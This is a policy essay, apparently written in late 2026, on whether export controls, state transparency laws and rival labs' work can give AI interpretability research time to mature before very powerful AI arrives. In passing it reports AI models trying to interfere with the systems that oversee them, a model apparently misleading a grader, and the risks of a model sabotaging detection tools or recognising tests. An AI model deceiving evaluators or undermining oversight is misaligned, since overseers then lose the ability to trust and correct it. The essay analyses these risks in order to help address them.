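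Anthropic described a similar risk in its share-offering filing of 26 October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company said subtle misaligned behaviour by its models could compromise safety research and introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. The company also said that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss such behaviour. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the risk is. But Anthropic also states as fact in the filing that AI models, including its own, have tried to interfere with systems that evaluate or oversee them.

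Researchers can partly protect themselves by testing the finished tool instead of trusting whoever built it. A tool that finds 30 different planted flaws can find flaws of those kinds, even if an untrustworthy model wrote all its code. But researchers have to keep the planted flaws hidden from the model, or it could build a tool that finds those flaws and misses others.

Researchers could also use an older model that is probably too weak to carry out a subtle deception, which would be safer but slower. In the illustrative case where AI progresses at twice its old pace, interpretability has to progress at 2.5 times its old pace to mature in time. If the older model allowed only 1.8 times the old pace, interpretability would mature about nine months too late.

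## Whether export controls can buy time for interpretability

Nine months is also roughly the lead that American AI companies have over Chinese ones. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposed to use such a lead as a "security buffer". His reasoning has four steps:

1. Export controls on advanced chips slow down Chinese AI developers.
2. The United States and other democracies therefore gain a lead of one or two years.
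3. They spend part of that lead on interpretability, by waiting before they build very powerful AI.
4. The rest of the lead keeps them ahead of China.

If American companies are the first to build very powerful AI, export controls only make it less risky for them to wait, and do not directly delay it. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei gave the example that the United States might use six months of a two-year lead to make its own systems safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile. He pointed out that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, and that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. A lead therefore provides extra time only to the extent that it comes from slowing China down.

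By December 2026, export controls seemed to be slowing Chinese AI developers. But the American lead was probably less than a year, and nobody had a way to make American companies use it to give interpretability research more time.

### US chip policy from April 2025 to December 2026

Amodei's plan depended on export controls that were "effective and well-enforced". For most of the 19 months after he proposed it, the US government loosened its controls or left them unchanged.

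In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, but kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That summer it again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Amodei had wanted banned. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that smugglers had also brought $1 billion worth of banned chips into China since April. In November the government suspended for a year its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025), China agreed in exchange to suspend new controls on rare earths, which American industry needs.

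The largest concession involved the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026), the government took 25% of the value of each shipment and capped sales to China at half of sales in the United States. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. By November Nvidia had stopped selling the chip to China, partly because Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry.

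Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. A 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

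A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this loophole. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% efficiency, that many chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to catch runs of that size. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule counts capacity in linked data centres together, so a developer can't easily split a run into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

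It is unclear how strictly the government will apply the rule. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the same agency used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate this.

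Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act:

- **The Chip Security Act** targets smuggling by requiring ways to tell where exported chips are.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres, which could put the November rule on firmer legal ground.
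- **The Match Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop servicing the machines China already has.

None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. If the bills become law, the United States will have something close to the controls Amodei asked for about 20 months earlier. He had wanted policy to target 2026 and 2027, and 2026 is almost over.

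### How far behind Chinese developers are

In January 2025, Amodei judged DeepSeek V3, then the leading Chinese model, to be close to American models seven to ten months older, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Almost two years later, the gap is about the same. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. In its analysis of a possible US slowdown, ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's average of about seven months and adds two, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Nine months is a reasonable central estimate, well short of the one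 to two years in Amodei's original argument.

The gap is surprisingly small given that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

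Suppose each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth about 3.25 months, and with an advantage of R times

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ R

Halving China's computing power would therefore add only about three months. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 170 times, even without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a higher estimate, of one to two years for a tenfold advantage. On that estimate, the United States would already have the lead Amodei wanted if Chinese developers were not learning so much from American models. Stopping distillation may thus add more to the lead than another round of chip controls.

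American companies are also trying to do that, which makes it hard to tell how much effect the chip rule is having. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The Business Times' sources blame the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and say the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule's expected effect is clearest for Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models and rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. If each release were as big a step as before but came half as often, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. But it might make each step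 larger, and it could still get some computing power abroad. It has been trying to rent more in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

Moonshot is also more exposed than most Chinese developers to curbs on overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap for Chinese models could grow to about nine months, from three to six now. That would be a real gain, but this estimate of the current gap is lower than most, and the larger gap would still be less than a year.

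Critics often object that export controls push China to build its own chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls to the restrictions on satellite exports that he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to make satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

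The number of chips is a poor measure of their total power, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. He is right if very powerful AI arrives in 2027. If it takes until the mid-2030s, the controls might be losing their effect when the buffer is needed, though interpretability would have had much longer to mature.

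### How much of the lead can be spent

If the United States is nine months ahead and wants to keep three months in reserve, it can wait six months. A three-month reserve isn't excessive, because estimates of the lead differ by at least that much. If the true lead were only six months, waiting six months would use up all of it.

The effect on interpretability depends on how fast the research is going. In the earlier illustration, five years of interpretability work remained and very powerful AI was one year away, so without extra time the research had to go five times as fast as before.

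| Lead over China | Time to spend after a 3-month reserve | Speed-up interpretability needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3.3 times |
| 12 months | 9 months | 2.9 times |
| 24 months | 21 months | 1.8 times |

Six months helps a good deal, but interpretability still has to speed up much more than AI does. Amodei's example was more cautious. He imagined using only a quarter of the lead, which is about ten weeks if the lead is nine months.

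Waiting may shorten the American lead by less than this simple subtraction suggests, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. In the Institute for Progress' figures, computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead, and distillation halves it to 6.5 months. If American companies stood still for six months, the lead from computing power would fall to seven months. If distillation still halved it, the actual lead would be 3.5 months, so waiting six months would shorten it by only three. At that rate, the United States could wait a year and still keep three months of a nine-month lead. But a year is an optimistic upper limit, because distillation would probably close more than half the gap if Chinese developers had extra time to study the same American models.

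ChinaTalk also considers having companies keep building new models but wait longer before releasing them. This would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use. Interpretability researchers would also have longer to examine each model before customers got it. But waiting would not reduce the danger from models that companies use internally, and very powerful AI would arrive just as soon.

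### Why no single company can spend it

American companies share the lead over China, and they are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of China. It can wait two months before the rival overtakes it. If it waits six, the rival will be four months ahead, and very powerful AI will arrive only two months later than it would have. For the delay to last all six months, every American company near the front has to wait.

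Amodei acknowledged this problem in a 2025 footnote to the passage on the buffer. He was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, because AI is so valuable. He compared fighting the market head-on to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe." He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of it.

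This makes the plan partly circular. Interpretability needs a slowdown to give it time to mature, but the slowdown depends on evidence that interpretability is supposed to provide. The Hugging Face incident in 2026 could have broken this circle, because it provided alarming evidence from behaviour alone. Yet by early December the main voluntary delay was still Anthropic's six-week one, which was expected to have an effect of only a few days.

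A law could solve the problem between American companies. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that one law can bind all Western companies, which gives them a way to coordinate that the United States and China lack. He was still asking for such a law in November 2026. By then Congress was close to passing bills that would widen the American lead over China, but the law that would let the country use that lead to slow down was still an outline in an essay. The government did not intend to use the lead that way, since President Trump had rejected a slowdown outright.

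### A model of the race between two states

Even if the American government could make its companies wait, it would have to want to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a state would choose to pause for its own sake. The researchers come from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, a figure they base on expert surveys, while pausing carries none but slows a state down. Four quantities affect the choice:

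- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing the race does no harm to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of catastrophe, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A simplified version shows how the gap matters. Assume that the winner takes everything and, first, that the two states are level. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing is therefore the better choice unless a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good (C > 2.3). If the other side is already racing, a state gains nothing by pausing, because the risk remains and it gives up its chance of winning.

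Suppose the frontrunner is so far ahead that it would almost certainly win even while pausing. Pausing is then worth nearly 1 to it, and racing is worth at most 0.85. The laggard gets nothing by pausing, so it will race unless C is above about 5.7.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes in their full model:

| Outcome | What happens | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
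| Trust | Both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race | The cost is high, but pausing alone is too risky |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The gap is wide, and the laggard fears catastrophe too little |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are close together, and both fear losing more than catastrophe |

The model supports Amodei's claim that a slowdown is hardest when the two countries are level, and that a wide lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to wait. But it also suggests that the laggard may keep racing, so the frontrunner can wait only as long as its lead lasts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this, finding that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a game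 are weak evidence about governments, but the finding suggests that widening the gap could make China less careful.

Here, partial progress on interpretability would make each race safer but give states less reason to avoid one. If better tools cut the risk posed by racing from 15% to 5%, two evenly matched states would keep racing until C reached 9, instead of 2.3.

The model has two important limitations. It assumes a pause is perfectly safe, which favours pausing, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. It also treats the United States as a single player. If the players were two American companies a few months apart in AI development and not bound by law, the same reasoning would usually lead them to race.

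### Whether controls make cooperation harder

If China keeps racing, a long slowdown eventually requires its agreement, and some critics think export controls make that agreement less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition, in which the United States aims to slow Chinese AI, has already held back an international framework for safe AI. China's response to Amodei's September essay fits this view. The essay called for both tighter controls and global coordination, and Alberto reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

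In the game-theory model, export controls could make it easier for the United States to pause by widening the gap. But they may also increase hostility, which Roussel and colleagues count as part of the winner's advantage, and a greater advantage makes a joint pause harder to sustain.

So far, export controls seem to complicate cooperation without ruling it out. The two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, while controls on the most advanced chips were in force. The rare earths deal also shows that Washington can trade controls for something it wants, so in principle it could offer to relax some of them in exchange for verifiable limits on AI.

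The MATCH Act would make such a trade harder. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the act would write the controls on chipmaking equipment into law, so no president could lift them alone. That would protect the buffer from reversals like those in 2025, but would leave negotiators with less to offer.

### Whether the lead has to come first

Amodei replies to critics of the controls that without an American lead there would be no slowdown to negotiate over. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI safety laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. If the two countries were level, he thought, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and only very strong evidence of danger could change that. He was sceptical that talks with China would achieve much, but thought the United States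 should try.

This seems right about a country with no lead, but it is less clear what it implies for one that is already six to twelve months ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people in Washington had told her tighter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone could make the same argument with a twelve-month lead.

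According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November 2026 that the United States already had a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, while also backing the three chip bills. But Amodei has also written that the lead should be "as large as possible", which doesn't indicate when to start using it. The government could settle this by announcing in advance how large the lead must be before it would require American companies to slow down, and how much of that lead it would keep in reserve.

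## Whether transparency rules and competition bring in other laboratories

Extra time helps interpretability only if laboratories use it to study their models. Amodei wanted more laboratories to do this, so in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he proposed rules requiring AI companies to publish how they use interpretability, and he appealed directly to rivals, academics and neuroscientists to work on it. By December 2026 California and New York had passed disclosure laws, but neither mentions interpretability. Other laboratories had produced a good deal of interpretability work, though much of it continued projects they had begun before he wrote.

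### Disclosure without a duty to scan

Amodei opposed making companies scan their models because it was too early to say what such a law should require. He hoped instead that publication would start a "race to the top" by letting companies learn from each other and showing which of them were behaving more responsibly.

He was probably right about mandates. The obvious tool to require in April 2025 was the sparse autoencoder, and Google DeepMind had just found that a much simpler probe was better at detecting harmful intent. A law written that month could have made every company use the weaker method. In June 2026 Amodei described a similar problem with Anthropic's own policies. He said that when the company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.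 Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

Companies and outside researchers can learn from published methods even if no law requires publication. For example, outsiders have tried Anthropic's Jacobian lens on other models, and their mixed results would help a company decide whether to adopt it.

Rewarding careful companies is harder, because outsiders have to be able to tell which companies are careful. They learn very little from a statement that a company "used interpretability", but would learn a lot from the share of planted flaws that its auditors missed.

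### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside evaluators;
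- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No rule requires a company to scan its models for deception, and a company that does so can leave the scan out of its summary.

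California's law may not cover many important models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that figure includes the later stages of training, as the law's count does, those models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, so the law can't be much of the reason.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving the company in order to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Interpretability could help a company recognise this kind of deception, so a company that doesn't look inside its models will have less to report. This gives companies an incentive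 not to look, though a weak one, since the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The public also learns little about models that a company uses only internally. The summaries that go to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and the public report is due only when outsiders get the model. A model with a hidden goal could therefore help train its successor before the company had to publish anything.

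New York's RAISE Act closely copies California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to all the duties.

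The New York law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may add publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore ask large developers to publish how they use interpretability, and how well it works, without a new law.

Both states considered requiring independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that California's legislators removed the requirement before passing their bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version left out third-party audits too. Companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any.

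### What the companies publish

Anthropic does most of what Amodei proposed. Its recent system cards all include evidence from interpretability, some of it unflattering, such as a case where Claude Mythos Preview apparently tried to mislead a grader.

The most notable safety findings that Google published in late 2026 concerned Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning, and OpenAI's concerned GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. Both disclosures were serious, and OpenAI's was embarrassing, but they don't show how far either company examines a model's activations before release.

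This makes it hard to compare the three companies. If a system card doesn't mention a scan, the company may not have run one, or it may have disliked the result.

A disclosure can also mislead when everything in it is true. Suppose a company uses an interpretability tool in 20 investigations and the tool helps in four. If the system card describes only those four, readers will think the tool works much better than it does. California and New York both ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company broke the law by publishing four accurate anecdotes. Anthropic was selective about other evidence in August 2026, when it didn't tell the public how close it thought AI had come to doubling the speed of its research.

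A better rule would require companies to publish how many deliberately flawed models they tested, how many of the flaws their auditors found, and how often the auditors reported a flaw in a sound model. This would largely answer Amodei's 2025 objection, because a law can require companies to report results without prescribing a tool. Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their tests private, since published descriptions can end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the tests. Publishing only the totals would reveal much less.

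### From transparency to testing

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought that disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended transparency as the right policy for 2025, when the dangers were still too vague to write good rules about. He had changed his mind mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that regulators should require testing and auditing, and should block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards.

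Anthropic (2026) set out the details the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted version, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. The review would cover whether the redactions were appropriate, which would partly solve the problem of selective disclosure.

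Anthropic also anticipated that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law | Law from January 2027 | Proposal |
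| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Power to block a model on safety grounds | No | No | Yes, in several possible forms |
| Mentions interpretability | No | No | No |

Anthropic's own proposal doesn't mention interpretability, although its chief executive had called just over a year earlier for companies to disclose how they use it. One explanation is that a framework meant to last shouldn't name particular methods. Testing for loss of control could include interpretability, but only if the evaluator has access to a model's internals. Anthropic proposed "access to the developer's most capable models" without saying whether this includes their weights and activations. An evaluator who could only send prompts might do no better than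 the team that failed the 2025 auditing game.

Anthropic's later lobbying was less ambitious. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill already before the House, and that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

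This was at most a partial reversal, because in June Anthropic had listed court enforcement as one option and said that legislators could start with a lighter approach. The change on state laws is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

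### Where federal rules stand

The federal government had no binding law of this kind by early December 2026, but it had put a good deal of informal pressure on companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The same month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, and lifted the controls a few weeks later.

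In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Outside auditing may therefore begin before any law requires it. Whether the audits include interpretability will depend on what the auditors know how to do and what the companies let them see.

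Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Under the version introduced in July, the government would license the reviewers and could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
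- **The MONITOR Act** would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act looks the most promising for interpretability, because evaluators inside a company can more easily examine a model's internals than evaluators who have to ask for access. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law on January 1, 2027, they would not start until mid-2028, too late if very powerful AI arrives in 2027.

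Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can pass a bill unless senators filibuster it, but they are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. A strong law would therefore need either President Trump's agreement or many Republican votes, and Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". State governments may act sooner.

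### The appeal to rivals and academics

Besides looking to legislators, Amodei appealed to Google DeepMind and OpenAI and warned them that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions. He wrote that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

The threat is a sensible way to get a rival's attention, but commercial competition may lead companies to work on the wrong problem. A mortgage lender needs to know which facts about an applicant led to a refusal, but not whether the model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A company could therefore sell very good explanations of loan decisions while making little progress on detecting deception. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods secret, whereas the case for disclosure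 depends on sharing them.

He argued to academics that interpretability resembles basic science and that researchers can study much of it without huge computing resources. He told neuroscientists that some of the findings might apply to brains. He also complained of cultural resistance in universities. He had heard that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what seemed to be a pretext, and he called this self-defeating if true.

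Academics can study open models cheaply, but the most worrying behaviour appears in the most capable models, whose weights companies keep secret. University researchers can still develop methods and check other people's claims, as they did with sparse autoencoders, but they can't examine the internals of Claude Mythos Preview for hidden behaviour unless Anthropic gives them access.

### What others have built

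Google DeepMind made the largest contribution to open research. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, and making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The company's interpretability team had already given fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority, but a tool that a laboratory no longer considers its most promising can still save outside researchers a great deal of money.

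OpenAI tried to build models that are easier to understand. In November 2025 its researchers described small language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They could then trace the circuit a model uses to choose between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of quoted text in a program. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. Nobody will build a frontier model this way while it takes that much computing power, so for now the method is a way to study how small models work.

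Private investors have also put money into the field. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Public money has been much scarcer. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large open models over the internet. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a government research programme on interpretability, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but the plan did not itself provide funding.

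Amodei's essay probably caused little of this. Goodfire announced its first large round a week before the essay appeared, and Bau's project won its grant in 2024. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind had already released the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Both companies might well have done what they did next without the essay. The White House plan came three months after the essay and may have been influenced by it, but many other people were asking for the same thing.

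The clearest effect of Amodei's essay was on the debate, since it helped prompt Nanda's sceptical essay. That was useful, but Amodei had wanted to bring other laboratories into interpretability research.

A better test would be to compare how many people each laboratory had working on interpretability, and how much computing power they could use, before and after April 2025. Goodfire's guess of fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025 provides a baseline for the whole field. Even if that number has since doubled, interpretability may have become a smaller share of AI research, which has also grown quickly. A disclosure law could easily require large developers to publish their staffing and computing figures. These would be better evidence of whether companies were taking part in a race to the top than any description of their methods.

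### Whether interpretability also speeds up AI

Bringing in more laboratories could backfire if what they learn about models helps them build more powerful ones. Some research has already done so, such as the work on word order that Potts describes. In 2022, researchers at Stanford designed a new kind of language model partly by testing whether it could continue patterns from earlier in a text, a skill that interpretability researchers had studied in existing models. Companies that expect to profit from interpretability will look for more results like these.

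How much this matters depends on the size of the two effects. In the earlier illustration, AI progresses at twice its old pace, researchers get one extra year, and interpretability has to progress at 2.5 times its old pace to mature in time. Suppose new recruits make interpretability progress 20% faster, at three times its old pace. They would cancel out that benefit only if they also made AI progress 50% faster, at three times its old pace. With no extra year, a 20% increase in AI's pace would be enough. Even a 20% increase seems unlikely, because interpretability is such a small part of AI research.

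Single discoveries are a greater worry than the average. If someone worked out exactly how models learn to reason, laboratories might use the result to train better models within weeks, while safety researchers might take years to turn it into a reliable test. Researchers could keep such a discovery private, but then other laboratories couldn't use it to check their own models. The safest results to share are probably those about detection, such as which kinds of flaw a tool misses, because they help auditors much more than they help people training models.
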